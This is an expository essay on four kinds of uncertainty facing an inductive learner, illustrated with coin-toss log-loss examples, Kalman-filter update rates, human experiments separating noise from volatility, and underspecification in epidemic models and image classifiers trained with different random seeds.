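# Stochasticity, underspecification, misspecification and nonstationarity: four kinds of uncertainty facing an inductive learner

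## The learner, its hypotheses and the four kinds of uncertainty

Inductive learning is the use of past observations to predict new ones. Examples include a doctor forecasting the course of an illness from earlier patients, a regression estimating house prices and a neural network sorting photographs. Their predictions are always uncertain because they go beyond the observations they are based on. Four kinds of uncertainty recur across statistics, machine learning, psychology and economics. Outcomes may be random (stochasticity). Several descriptions of the world may fit the observations equally well but disagree about what happens elsewhere (underspecification). Every description available to the learner may be wrong (misspecification). The process that produces the observations may change (nonstationarity). Distinguishing these is useful because a remedy for one can be useless or harmful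 for another. For example, discarding old data helps after the process has changed but wastes evidence if it hasn't.

A learner is any person, statistical method or machine that predicts in this way, and the environment is the process that produces its observations. The learner's hypothesis space is the set of descriptions of the environment that it can represent, for instance all straight lines, or all settings of a neural network's weights. When the true description is in the space, statisticians call the learning problem realizable. When it is not, a learner that chooses a single hypothesis can at best find the one in the space with the lowest expected loss on the environment.

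Many learners consider several hypotheses at once. A Bayesian learner starts by giving each hypothesis a weight, and these weights are its prior. As data arrive, it multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to the data, then rescales the weights so that they sum to one. The new weights are the posterior. To make a prediction, the learner averages the hypotheses' predictions using these weights.

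Log loss scores such predictions. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that a prediction gave to what happened, in bits when the logarithm is to base 2. A forecaster who gives heads a probability of 1/2 loses 1 bit either way. One who gives heads 0.7 loses 0.515 bits if heads comes up and 1.737 bits if tails does. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, a method for calibrating groups of classifiers, rely on the average of this score because it rewards confidence in correct predictions and heavily penalises confidence in wrong ones. Expected log loss has a floor, the entropy of the environment, which a forecaster reaches only by predicting with the true probabilities. Anyone who predicts with a distribution q when p is true pays an extra amount on average, the KL divergence of q from p:

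KL(p‖q) = Σ p log₂(p/q)

### Four questions about two coins

Suppose a learner's hypothesis space contains only two hypotheses about a coin, that heads has probability 0.7 or that heads has probability 0.3. The learner gives them equal prior probability. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.7 hypothesis by 7/3 and each tail divides them by 7/3, so the posterior depends only on the number of heads minus the number of tails.

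Stochasticity is the uncertainty that remains even when the learner knows the true hypothesis, because outcomes still vary. Suppose the coin is the 0.7 coin and the learner has all its weight on that hypothesis. It still loses 0.515 bits on seven tosses in ten and 1.737 bits on the other three, an average of 0.881 bits per toss. This average is the coin's entropy, and more tosses will not lower it.

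Underspecification occurs when several hypotheses fit the data. After one head and one tail, both hypotheses have given the data the same probability (0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21), so the posterior is even again. The learner gives heads 1/2 and loses 1 bit on the next toss, 0.119 bits more than it would lose on average if it knew the coin. Underspecification cannot be detected from this prediction alone, because a learner certain that the coin was fair would also give heads 1/2. Heiss and colleagues illustrate the difference with a patient who sees several doctors. The doctors may all admit that they are too unsure for a diagnosis, or they may confidently give conflicting diagnoses, and the patient ends up equally unsure in both cases. For larger hypothesis spaces, *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) proposes measuring underspecification as the share of the space, by volume, that fits the data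 yet gives different predictions on inputs unlike the data.

All of the learner's hypotheses may be false. Suppose the sequence alternates between heads and tails forever, starting with a head. The sequence isn't random, but neither hypothesis lets one toss depend on the toss before, so the learner can never learn the pattern. It loses 1 bit on the first head, which moves the weights to 0.7 and 0.3 and raises the predicted probability of heads to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. The next toss is a tail, which the learner gave a probability of 0.42, so it loses 1.252 bits. The tail makes the weights even again and the cycle repeats, with an average loss of about 1.126 bits a toss. A learner that ignored the data and always predicted 1/2 would lose only 1 bit a toss. Learning makes the predictions worse here because each head raises the predicted probability of heads just before a tail.

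This is misspecification, which differs from having a bad prior. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Supervised Learning* (2022) compares the two in linear regression. A learner whose prior is centred on the wrong value still arrives at the right model, and the extra error disappears as data accumulate, but a learner whose model lacks a relevant feature keeps some error however much data it gets. The paper uses "misspecified" for both, although only the missing feature puts the truth outside the hypothesis space.

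Under nonstationarity, the true distribution changes over time. Suppose the learner tosses the 0.7 coin 100 times, and someone then swaps it for the 0.3 coin. The first 100 tosses give about 70 heads and 30 tails, so the odds for the 0.7 coin are about (7/3)^40, or roughly 500 trillion to one. After the swap, tails outnumber heads by about 40 in every 100 tosses, so the odds take about 100 more tosses to return to even. Until the odds are close to even, the learner gives heads a probability of about 0.7 when the true probability is 0.3, and its log loss exceeds the entropy by about 0.49 bits per toss. The total excess loss during the recovery is about 49 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the odds at the moment of the swap. A longer stable period before the swap would have made this loss larger.

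Strictly speaking, a learner whose hypotheses all assume one permanent coin is also misspecified in a world where people swap coins. Nonstationarity has a separate name because the hypothesis space does contain a correct description of each stretch, and the error comes from pooling the two. Forgetting the early tosses would correct this error, but no amount of forgetting would let the same learner predict an alternating sequence. Each of the four labels describes an environment and a hypothesis space together, so a learner with a third hypothesis, "the coin may change at some point", would face neither problem here and would be uncertain only about when the change occurs.

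### Dividing the loss

Log loss puts the four on one scale. Write "past" for the process that produced the learner's data and "present" for the process that it now has to predict. Let H be the entropy of a process, L a predictor's expected log loss on it, and "best" the best hypothesis in the space for the past. Then the learner's present loss is the sum of four terms:

- Entropy: H(present)
- Misfit: L(best, past) − H(past)
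- Learning gap: L(learner, past) − L(best, past)
- Shift: [L(learner, present) − H(present)] − [L(learner, past) − H(past)]

Every term except L(learner, present) cancels, so the identity holds for any learner and any environment. The four coin cases have the following values, in bits per toss.

| Case | Entropy | Misfit | Learning gap | Shift | Present loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The learner knows it has the 0.7 coin | 0.881 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.881 |
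| One head and one tail so far | 0.881 | 0 | 0.119 | 0 | 1.000 |
| Alternating sequence | 0 | 1.126 | 0 | 0 | 1.126 |
| Just after the swap | 0.881 | 0 | near 0 | 0.489 | 1.370 |

In *Position*, a critique of how machine learning measures uncertainty, Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) use a closely related identity for an environment that does not change. They average over all the datasets and random starting points that training could have used, and split the expected loss into entropy, bias and variance. Bias is the divergence between the truth and the average trained predictor, and variance is the scatter of individual predictors around that average. The part of the bias that they call approximation error is the misfit, and the rest of the bias plus the variance is the learning gap.

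Most real cases are less tidy than the table. The learning gap can be negative: a learner that always weighted its two hypotheses equally would lose 1 bit per toss on the alternating sequence, 0.126 bits less than either hypothesis, because an average of two hypotheses can lie outside the hypothesis space. Underspecification causes a worse problem. Disagreements among hypotheses contribute to the learning gap only if they lead to different losses on past data. Otherwise, they appear in the shift term once the learner moves to conditions where the hypotheses differ. A large shift term therefore doesn't prove that the environment's laws have changed.

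### Doubt that more data removes, and doubt that it does not

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, builds a small example of such a tie, which translates easily into coins. There are two tables. At table A someone tosses a fair coin. At table B lies a coin that is either the 0.7 coin or the 0.3 coin, with even odds. All the learner's data come from table A, and its task is to predict a toss at table B. Both hypotheses give heads 1/2 at table A, so a million tosses there leave the posterior exactly where it started. The learner will lose 1 bit at table B, 0.119 bits of it for want of knowing the coin. In the identity this 0.119 falls wholly under shift, though neither coin has changed and only the table is different. (In Young's simplest version the coin at table B always lands the same way up, and the doubt is a full bit.)

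Tosses at table B would quickly resolve the uncertainty. By Young's bound, the uncertainty left after k tosses there shrinks at least as fast as 0.917^k, and after a hundred it is less than 0.0003 bits. Underspecification therefore comes in two types. Young calls it sample-reducible when more data from the same source would remove it, as with one head and one tail, where further tosses soon identify the coin. In the two-table example it is mechanism-reducible, which means that only data from a different source would reduce it.

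The border between the two is gradual in practice. If one toss in a thousand came from table B, the doubt would eventually vanish, but Young's lower bound implies that on average at least a quarter of it would remain after the first 3,000 tosses. For a learner with a limited number of tosses, this is practically the same as the pure case. In a version of the example with continuous inputs, Young proves that every further observation from the training region even increases the measured doubt about the query.

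### The view from inside the hypothesis space

A Bayesian learner can measure stochasticity and underspecification on its own. If its posterior gives the two coins equal probability, the next toss has an entropy of 0.881 bits under each hypothesis and 1 bit under the averaged prediction. The difference, 0.119 bits, measures how much the hypotheses disagree about the next toss, weighted by the probability the learner assigns to each. This is the mutual information between the hypothesis and the outcome, the standard measure of what a learner has yet to find out.

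Nothing comparable exists for misspecification and nonstationarity. The posterior weights of the hypotheses in the space sum to one, which leaves no weight for the possibility that none of them is true or that a different one will be true from tomorrow. For example, after every pair of tosses, the learner with the alternating sequence gives the two coins equal weight. The standard calculation then attributes 0.881 bits to chance and 0.119 bits to doubt about which coin it has, even though the sequence involves no chance and the learner has neither coin.

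Jiménez and colleagues found the same error in a deep ensemble, a set of neural networks that start training from different random settings and whose disagreement is used to measure uncertainty. They generated data from a curve that wiggles sharply, with almost no noise, over one stretch of inputs. Regularisation (pressure during training towards simple functions) kept the networks from following the wiggles, and all of them missed in much the same way. The ensemble greatly overestimated the noise there, while the networks' disagreement stayed low. *DEUP* (2021) explains more generally that the spread among hypotheses cannot reveal an error they all share. Jiménez and colleagues add that a large neural network can represent almost any function, so the truth may well be formally in the space even when limited data and regularisation keep training from reaching it, with much the same effect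 on the uncertainty estimate.

Spreading weight over several hypothesis spaces would not rule this problem out, because together they form a larger space, and the truth can lie outside that too. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) also judge the idea impractical in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*.

A learner can get some warning by keeping a running comparison between its actual loss and the loss its own probabilities imply. On the alternating sequence, they imply an average loss of about 0.99 bits a toss, but it loses 1.126. Just after the swap, they imply 0.88, but it loses 1.37. The learner can't tell from the gap alone whether it is missing a hypothesis or the environment has changed, and over a short stretch bad luck can also produce a gap.

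### The older split into aleatoric and epistemic

The coin examples involve four kinds of uncertainty, but the established vocabulary has only two terms. Hüllermeier and Waegeman define aleatoric uncertainty as the part due to inherently random effects, and epistemic uncertainty as the part due to a lack of knowledge. Their illustration is the Swahili word "kichwa", which means either "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili may be as unsure of its meaning as of the result of a coin toss, but only the meaning can be looked up.

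Aleatoric uncertainty is stochasticity. Hüllermeier and Waegeman divide epistemic uncertainty into two parts. Approximation uncertainty is about how far the learner's chosen hypothesis is from the best one in the space, which covers underspecification that more data would cure. Model uncertainty is about how far the best hypothesis in the space is from the best possible predictor, which is misspecification. (Confusingly, the "approximation error" of Jiménez and colleagues corresponds to model uncertainty, not approximation uncertainty.) Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention nonstationarity only in an aside, where they write that one can estimate a coin's bias from a run of tosses and give a confidence interval, but if someone may replace the coin at any moment, assessing the uncertainty becomes as hard as predicting, and perhaps impossible.

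The two-table example is a problem for the usual gloss of aleatoric uncertainty as "irreducible" and epistemic uncertainty as "reducible". If the coin at table B always lands the same way up, the whole bit of uncertainty is epistemic as measured by mutual information. But epistemic uncertainty is commonly defined as the part that vanishes with more training data, and no amount of training data reduces this bit. Young proves from this that no classification can be consistent with both the measure and the definition. One could object that "reducible" only ever meant reducible by some data or other. Young replies that people assume the narrower meaning in practice, for example when a system responds to high epistemic uncertainty by collecting more of the same data. That seems right, and it is a reason to ask which data would help before calling uncertainty reducible.

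Other lists come closer to these four kinds. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (2018), on machines that seek out what they predict badly, traces prediction error to too little data, stochasticity, misspecification and failures of the training procedure, but omits change over time. Zhao (2026), in *Why Code, Why Now*, ranks learning problems by the feedback they offer, with separate levels for hypotheses that no observation can tell apart, targets that shift in response to learning, and noisy observations, but none for misspecification. Decision theorists distinguish risk, ambiguity and misspecification, as in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026). *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) adds a third kind to the older pair, an "ontological" uncertainty about whether the analyst has chosen the right variables and categories.

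The fullest extension of the older split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty comes from physics, in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali, 2026), which divides the epistemic side into four parts. Training variability is the variation caused by random starting points and the order of the data when the dataset stays the same. Data variability is the variation caused by using another dataset of the same size. Model bias is the distance from the best hypothesis in the space to the truth, and domain shift is the distance between the law that held in training and the law that holds in use. Haußmann and colleagues relate these parts to the statistical and systematic errors that physicists usually report separately. Training and data variability are statistical, because they vanish with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. Model bias and domain shift are systematic,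 and a larger sample from the original domain does not reduce them.

Model bias matches the misfit term, and the two kinds of variability roughly match the learning gap. Haußmann and colleagues warn that the pieces are not strictly separable in practice, because a different dataset may also make training more or less stable, and a misspecified model behaves differently at different sample sizes. They also note that "aleatoric" covers both randomness that a more detailed description would remove, such as a die roll for someone who does not track the die's motion in detail, and randomness that no description would remove, such as the moment of a radioactive decay in standard quantum mechanics.

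Their domain shift is narrower than the shift term in the loss identity. Its formula compares the probabilities of outputs given inputs in training and in use. In the two-table example those probabilities never change, so the formula gives zero, even though the learner arrives at table B without knowing which coin is there.

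## People tracking a changing quantity: is a surprise noise or change?

Pulcu and Browning (2025), in *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, give the example of a drive to work that takes longer than usual. The driver should take the same route tomorrow if a lorry has broken down, but look for another if roadworks have begun, even though the delay may be identical. The lorry is an example of stochasticity and the roadworks of nonstationarity. A learner should give a new observation little weight if it is noisy and a lot of weight if the world has changed.

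### How far a surprise should move an estimate

Suppose a learner tracks a quantity that drifts. At every step the quantity moves by a random amount with mean zero and variance v, and the learner then sees its value plus random noise with variance s. Psychologists call v the volatility and s the stochasticity. The learner keeps an estimate and corrects it after each outcome:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (outcome − old estimate)

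The difference in brackets is the prediction error. The update rate α, which many papers call the learning rate, is the fraction of that error by which the estimate moves. The learner adopts the latest outcome as its estimate when α = 1 and ignores it when α = 0.

The Kalman filter is a formula for the best α when the learner knows v and s and both the drift and the noise follow a normal distribution. Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, use it as the starting point for a model of human and animal learning. Let w be the variance of the learner's uncertainty just after an outcome. The quantity then drifts, which raises the variance to P = w + v. The next outcome adds noise, so prediction errors have variance P + s. The best update rate is the share of this variance that comes from uncertainty about the quantity itself:

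α = P/(P + s)

The update reduces the uncertainty to (1 − α)P, which equals Ps/(P + s), and the next step of drift adds v again. After many steps the reduction and the increase balance, and P settles at the value that satisfies

P = Ps/(P + s) + v

This simplifies to P² − vP − vs = 0, whose positive solution is

P = (v + √(v² + 4vs))/2

The table gives four examples.

| Drift variance v | Noise variance s | P | Variance of prediction errors | Update rate α |
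|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 0.25 |
| 16 | 12 | 24 | 36 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 0.75 |

When the noise variance rises from 2 to 12, the best update rate halves to 0.25. When the drift variance then rises from 1 to 16, the best rate rises to 0.67. Both changes make prediction errors larger, but the best rate depends only on the ratio of drift variance to noise variance. The update rate also determines how quickly the learner forgets. At 0.25, the last five outcomes supply about three quarters of the estimate, while at 0.67 the last two supply almost nine tenths.

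In two rows of the table, prediction errors have the same standard deviation, 4, but the learner should respond to them differently. It should move a quarter of the way towards each outcome when v = 1 and s = 12, and three quarters of the way when v = 9 and s = 4. A learner that swaps these fractions raises its mean squared error from 16 to 20.3 in the first case and from 16 to 25.1 in the second.

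### Telling drift from noise

A learner can tell these two cases apart from the order of the outcomes, but not from the size of the errors. Noise affects only one outcome, so a jump caused by noise tends to reverse, whereas drift persists and makes successive outcomes resemble each other. In the drifting example, the change from one outcome to the next has variance v + 2s, and its covariance with the following change is −s. The correlation between successive changes is therefore −0.48 when v = 1 and s = 12, but only −0.24 when v = 9 and s = 4. Piray and Daw use a closely related cue, the correlation between successive outcomes, which drift raises and noise lowers. They say this cue is why a learner can estimate both variances from outcomes alone.

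This takes time because, over twenty outcomes, chance alone typically shifts the correlation between changes by about 0.2, most of the difference between the two cases. Until more data arrive, many pairs of v and s fit about equally well, so a learner that has to estimate them faces underspecification as well as noise and drift. A learner that knows v, like the one that allowed for a swapped coin, can account for the drift when deciding how much to trust old data.

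Many real changes are sudden. *Making predictions in a changing world* (O'Reilly, 2013) shows that no constant update rate works well when long stable periods end in jumps. A high rate makes the estimate follow the noise during stable periods, while a low rate makes it slow to recover after a jump. Economic forecasting rules that adapt after a break face the same trade-off. A better learner varies its rate after each outcome, based on how improbable that outcome would be if nothing had changed and how common it believes changes to be. Someone who expects a change once in 10,000 observations should require much more evidence of a change than someone who expects one in ten.

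### Experiments that changed one thing at a time

Yu and Dayan gave an influential early account in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention* (2005), which developed their proposal in *Expected and Unexpected Uncertainty* (2002). Expected uncertainty comes from the known unreliability of a cue, while unexpected uncertainty arises when observations differ so much from predictions that the context has probably changed. They proposed that the brain signals expected uncertainty with acetylcholine and unexpected uncertainty with norepinephrine (noradrenaline).

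Later authors often treat these terms as synonyms for stochasticity and volatility, which Piray and Daw consider a misreading. In the most detailed version of the earlier model, expected uncertainty covers both noise and gradual drift, and unexpected uncertainty covers only sudden jumps. A brain could therefore have both signals and still be unable to choose between update rates of 0.25 and 0.75 in the two cases above.

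Marshall, Mathys and colleagues (2016), in *Pharmacological Fingerprints of Contextual Uncertainty*, tested the chemical side of the proposal on 128 volunteers. Each took a placebo or a drug that blocks receptors for noradrenaline, acetylcholine or dopamine, then pressed buttons in response to 1,200 stimuli. The rule behind the sequence changed every 50 trials without warning. Marshall and colleagues concluded that noradrenaline influences learning about unexpected changes, which agrees with Yu and Dayan. Acetylcholine had a broader role than Yu and Dayan proposed, and seemed to affect how people divided their uncertainty between chance variation within a context and a switch to a new one.

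Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues studied the update rate in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (2007). Participants chose repeatedly between two options whose chances of reward stayed the same in a stable phase but kept reversing in a volatile one. They used higher update rates in the volatile phase, as they should. A Bayesian learner that estimated volatility from the outcomes predicted 87% of choices. A simple learner with a constant update rate and 18 adjustable parameters predicted 85%, and a version with 36 predicted 86%. These differences are small, but the part of the Bayesian learner that predicted outcomes had no parameters for the researchers to adjust. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, also followed the optimal estimate of volatility when participants saw each outcome.

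People may behave much like an optimal learner without performing its calculations. In *A nonlinear relationship between prediction errors and learning rates in human reinforcement-learning*, Ikwunne, Parham and Pulcu (2025) doubt that such complex models plausibly describe human learning. They propose simpler rules in which the update rate depends directly on the size of the latest error.

Experiments of this kind also did not manipulate noise. They could not do so independently, because the variance of a win-or-lose outcome depends only on the probability of winning. In another group of experiments, Nassar and colleagues asked people to predict numbers, and varied the noise while keeping the rate of jumps constant. Participants lowered their update rates when the noise increased. Piray and Daw point out that a model that estimates only volatility predicts the opposite, because it treats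 the extra noise as evidence of change. Research on age differences has a similar gap. *Expecting the unexpected* (Topel, Ma and colleagues, 2023), a review of learning in adolescence, found that most developmental studies focus on either stochastic or volatile outcomes.

### When a learner can represent only one of the two

Piray and Daw's model estimates volatility and stochasticity together. It keeps a set of guesses about the two variances, about 100 in practice, runs a Kalman filter for each guess, and reweights the guesses using Bayes' rule. If the model attributes a surprise to noise, it no longer treats that surprise as evidence of drift, and vice versa. In simulations with two levels of each variance, the model raised its update rate when volatility was higher and lowered it when stochasticity was higher.

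Piray and Daw then disabled one part of the model at a time. In a version that could not estimate noise, the response to noise reversed, so the update rate went up when the noise increased. A version that could not estimate volatility lowered its update rate when volatility increased.

The Kalman formulas help explain the reversal. Suppose a learner is certain that s = 2 and adjusts its estimate of v until its expected prediction errors are as large as its actual ones. If the truth is v = 1 and s = 2, it settles on the correct update rate of 0.50. If the noise variance then rises to 12, the correct rate falls to 0.25, but the learner attributes the larger errors to drift and its rate climbs to 0.91. The opposite mistake is just as severe. Suppose the true s is 12, and a learner is certain that v = 1 and adjusts only its estimate of s. If v rises from 1 to 16, the learner's rate should rise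 from 0.25 to 0.67, but it attributes the larger errors to noise and its rate falls to about 0.10. Both learners are misspecified once the variance they hold fixed has changed.

The model also offers a new interpretation of an old dispute about conditioning, in which an animal learns that a cue predicts an outcome. Mackintosh argued that animals learn faster about cues that have been reliable, while Pearce and Hall argued that they learn faster about cues that have been followed by surprises. Experiments support both views. Hall and Pearce trained rats to expect a moderate shock after a tone, then omitted the shock on a few trials. When the shock later became stronger, these rats learned about the change faster than rats that had experienced no omissions. The partial reinforcement extinction effect supports Mackintosh's view. Animals take longer to stop responding after the food ends if a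 cue brought food on only half of the trials than if it always did.

In Piray and Daw's simulations, the same learner produces both results. It interprets a few omissions after a long regular stretch as change, so its estimated volatility and update rate rise. It interprets rewards that are irregular from the beginning as noise, so its update rate falls. A model that estimates only volatility gets the partial reinforcement result wrong because it predicts faster learning after irregular rewards. Piray and Daw limit their claim to learning rates for single cues, which are only part of what the two theories address.

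Studies of damage to the amygdala, a brain region involved in associative learning, support the predicted reversal more directly. In an experiment by Holland and Gallagher, healthy rats learned faster after a shift in the relation between a light, a tone and food. Rats with damage to part of the amygdala learned more slowly after the shift than rats with the same damage that had experienced no shift. The model predicts this if the damage prevents rats from estimating volatility, because they then attribute the surprise to noise. The same assumption would also explain why amygdala damage impaired monkeys more when a perfectly reliable reward rule reversed than when an unreliable one did, although the reliable rule is much easier to learn. Reversing a reliable rule produces larger surprises, so misattributing them to noise does more harm.

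The most debated reinterpretation concerns anxiety. Several studies had found that anxious people adjust their update rates less between stable and volatile conditions, which researchers attributed to a problem with estimating volatility. Piray and Daw suggest that anxious people instead underestimate noise, and so mistake chance events for signs of change. They would then update quickly even in stable conditions, leaving little room for an increase when conditions become volatile. If so, anxious people should have higher update rates in general. Huang and colleagues found this among 122 people, with anxious participants more likely to switch options after a loss. Browning and colleagues found no significant overall difference. Piray and Daw note that the estimate from that study's stable condition was in the predicted direction, but this is weak support (correlation 0.26, p = 0.16).

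All these reinterpretations fit one model to existing results, and Piray and Daw acknowledge that many of the individual findings may have other explanations. A stronger test has to vary noise and change independently in the same people.

### Experiments that vary noise and change independently

Pulcu and Browning did this with 70 participants, who chose between two shapes to win money and avoid losing it. In some blocks the average outcome stayed constant, and in others it jumped every 9 to 15 trials. The noise around the average had a standard deviation of either 5 or 35 pence. High-noise blocks with a constant average and low-noise blocks with jumps covered a similar range of amounts, so participants could tell them apart only from the order of the outcomes.

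Participants raised their update rates when the average jumped, but noise had no consistent effect. In blocks with a constant average, more noise led to higher update rates. An ideal Bayesian observer given the same outcomes raised its rate in response to change and lowered it in response to noise. Pulcu and Browning reproduced the human pattern by making the observer's estimates of noise and volatility coarser, in the extreme case only "high" or "low". The version that best matched participants' choices estimated noise more coarsely than volatility, and tended to mistake noisy trials for volatile ones. On this reading, people often fail to recognise noise, but respond sensibly when they do.

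Pulcu and Browning set the coarse observer's degree of coarseness to match participants' choices, so a good fit to those choices is weak evidence for the model. They therefore also tested it against the size of participants' pupils, which widen when people revise their beliefs. Pupils were larger on trials that the coarse observer classified as volatile or low in noise, but their size did not follow the true block types in this way. The coarse observer's noise estimate also explained some variation in pupil size that the ideal observer's estimates did not, though this result was only narrowly significant (p = 0.04).

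These participants did worse with noise than those in the experiments by Nassar and colleagues, probably because their problem was harder. In the earlier experiments, the noise had a standard deviation of 5 or 10 while the average jump was about 100, so people could easily tell the two apart.

A much larger experiment produced a more favourable result. Fang and Piray (2026), in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, asked 2,532 people to move a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by a hidden bird. The bird drifted from trial to trial, and wind blew the bags off course. The bucket's position showed each participant's estimate, so Fang and Piray could measure the update rate directly by comparing each movement of the bucket with the preceding error. On average, people raised their update rates when the bird drifted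 more and lowered them when the wind was stronger. The same pattern had appeared in *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans*, an earlier study with this task. It appeared again when 723 of the participants did two tasks with win-or-lose outcomes, although Fang and Piray had to infer the update rates from a model in those tasks.

The instructions are one likely reason for the difference. Participants given the story about the bird and the wind were told that there were two sources of variation, so both explanations were in their hypothesis space from the start. Pulcu and Browning told participants that the best option might change, but did not explain the different forms of uncertainty. The tasks also differed in other ways (for example, one used gradual drift and the other sudden jumps), so a direct test would have to give the same task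 with and without the story.

Two other experiments also found departures from the model. McCoy and Lawson (2025), in *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity*, gave 80 people, and then another 160, a choice between two cups, one of which was more likely to hide a coin. The better cup changed three or seven times per block. More frequent reversals raised update rates only when noise was low. Pulcu and Browning's participants showed a similar pattern, but the ideal observer in that study did not. The Kalman formula does not predict it either, since raising v from 1 to 16 increases the best rate by about 0.4 whether s is 2 or 12. In *Environmental uncertainty shapes human effort learning*, where people adjusted their effort from trial to trial, both noise and volatility lowered the update rate, whereas the model prescribes a higher rate when volatility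 increases.

The averages also hide large differences between people. Fang and Piray looked for the two reversals that the disabled models had shown. They found 349 people who raised their update rates when noise increased but responded correctly to volatility, and 315 who lowered their update rates when volatility increased but responded correctly to noise. These two groups make up about a quarter of the sample. Another 526 people responded correctly to both, and the rest fitted none of the three groups. Fang and Piray argue that their criteria are strict enough to exclude people who would qualify because of measurement error. They have not yet tested whether people would fall into the same groups a second time.

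The evidence that anxious people mistake noise for change is mixed. The 349 people who mistook noise for change scored higher on anxiety and depression than the 315 who mistook change for noise (p = 0.023), but the overall comparison of the three groups was not significant (p = 0.071). Across the whole sample, anxiety and depression were unrelated to how people responded to noise, but they were associated with higher update rates in general, as Piray and Daw had predicted. In McCoy and Lawson's smaller experiment, more anxious people showed a greater increase in switching after losses when noise was high, but in the larger one anxiety was related to how often people repeated a choice after a win.

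## Image and medical models with equal test scores: several hypotheses fit

With enough outcomes, people tracking a drifting quantity can tell drift from noise. Other hypotheses, like the two about the coin at table B, fit equally well however much data of the same kind arrives. The best-known example comes from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who called an object "grue" if it is green and someone observes it before some future date t, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far is green and was examined before t, so it is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit these observations equally well, but they predict different colors for the first emerald dug up after t.

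This example shows underspecification, not nonstationarity, because no emerald changes colour. If the grue hypothesis is true, the emeralds not seen before t are already blue. Like the tosses at table A, the early emeralds leave the posterior equal to the prior, so a learner with even prior odds loses 1 bit on the first emerald after t. The emeralds alone can't explain why real learners predict green. That preference must come from the learner's prior, its vocabulary or its method of choosing among hypotheses that fit, which in a neural network depends partly on a random number.

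### An epidemic with two unknowns

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues study this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2022, first appeared in 2020). They define a pipeline as the full procedure for training and validating a predictor. Validation usually means scoring the predictor on held-out data, which are examples from the same source as the training data that were not used in training. A pipeline is underspecified if it can return many distinct predictors with equally strong held-out scores.

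One of their examples is a standard model of an epidemic. Each infected person infects others at a rate β per day while almost everyone is still susceptible, and stays infectious for D days on average. If S is the number of susceptible people in a population of N, the number of infected people grows at the daily rate

βS/N − 1/D

Early in the epidemic S/N is close to 1, so the growth rate is about β − 1/D. Early case counts let us estimate this difference but not β and D separately. The table shows three pairs of β and D with the same early growth rate. The last column uses the model's formula for the peak, 1 − (1 + ln βD)/(βD).

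| Infectious period D, in days | Infection rate β, per day | Early growth, per day | Share of population infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 15% |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 30% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 48% |

In all three cases, infections double about every three and a half days. The curves separate only as susceptible people become scarcer, which happens slowly at first. By the time 1% of the population has caught the disease, the growth rate has fallen to 0.196 in the first case and 0.1975 in the last, a difference that irregular reporting would easily hide. D'Amour and colleagues likewise found that models that fit early cases equally well predicted very different later courses. Following a few dozen patients to see how long they stay infectious would help distinguish the three cases much more than another week of case counts.

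### Networks that differ only in a random seed

Large neural networks have millions of unknowns, so nobody can list all the settings that fit. To look for different settings that fit equally well, D'Amour and colleagues trained the same network many times on the same data, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's initial weights and the order in which it receives the examples. They then compared the networks on the ordinary test and on stress tests, which measure properties that matter in use but that the ordinary test does not cover. If changing the seed substantially changes a property, the training pipeline does not determine that property.

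In *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and their colleagues (2021) trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They also tested BiT, a larger model already trained on 300 million other images, and varied the seed only in its final training on ImageNet. Most of the stress tests used strongly corrupted versions of the ordinary test pictures. Another, ObjectNet, uses photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy and, in brackets, the standard deviation between networks, both in percentage points.

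| Test | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Pixelation increases the spread in the ResNet-50 networks' scores more than twentyfold. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of the fifty networks should differ by about 11 points on pixelated pictures, but by only half a point on ordinary ones. Chance in the selection of 50,000 test pictures would move a score by only about 0.2 points, so the size of the test does not explain the larger spread. On ObjectNet, the ResNet-50 scores hardly vary, but the networks disagree about individual pictures much more often than on the ordinary test. Some of this disagreement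 is inevitable, because networks that make more errors have more chances to make different ones.

The table also shows that the seed accounts for only a small part of the failure. ResNet-50 loses 56 points on average when the pictures are pixelated, and every copy shares most of that loss. Several predictors may tie on the training data, with the training method always breaking the tie in the same direction. Alternatively, there may be what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural mismatch between training and use, where the best predictor for the training data is a bad one for the new setting. For example, if backgrounds predicted the labels of bird photographs better than the birds did, any pipeline that selected for the highest score would produce a model that relied on backgrounds. Variation between seeds is enough to prove that a pipeline is underspecified, but an underspecified pipeline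 may not show any.

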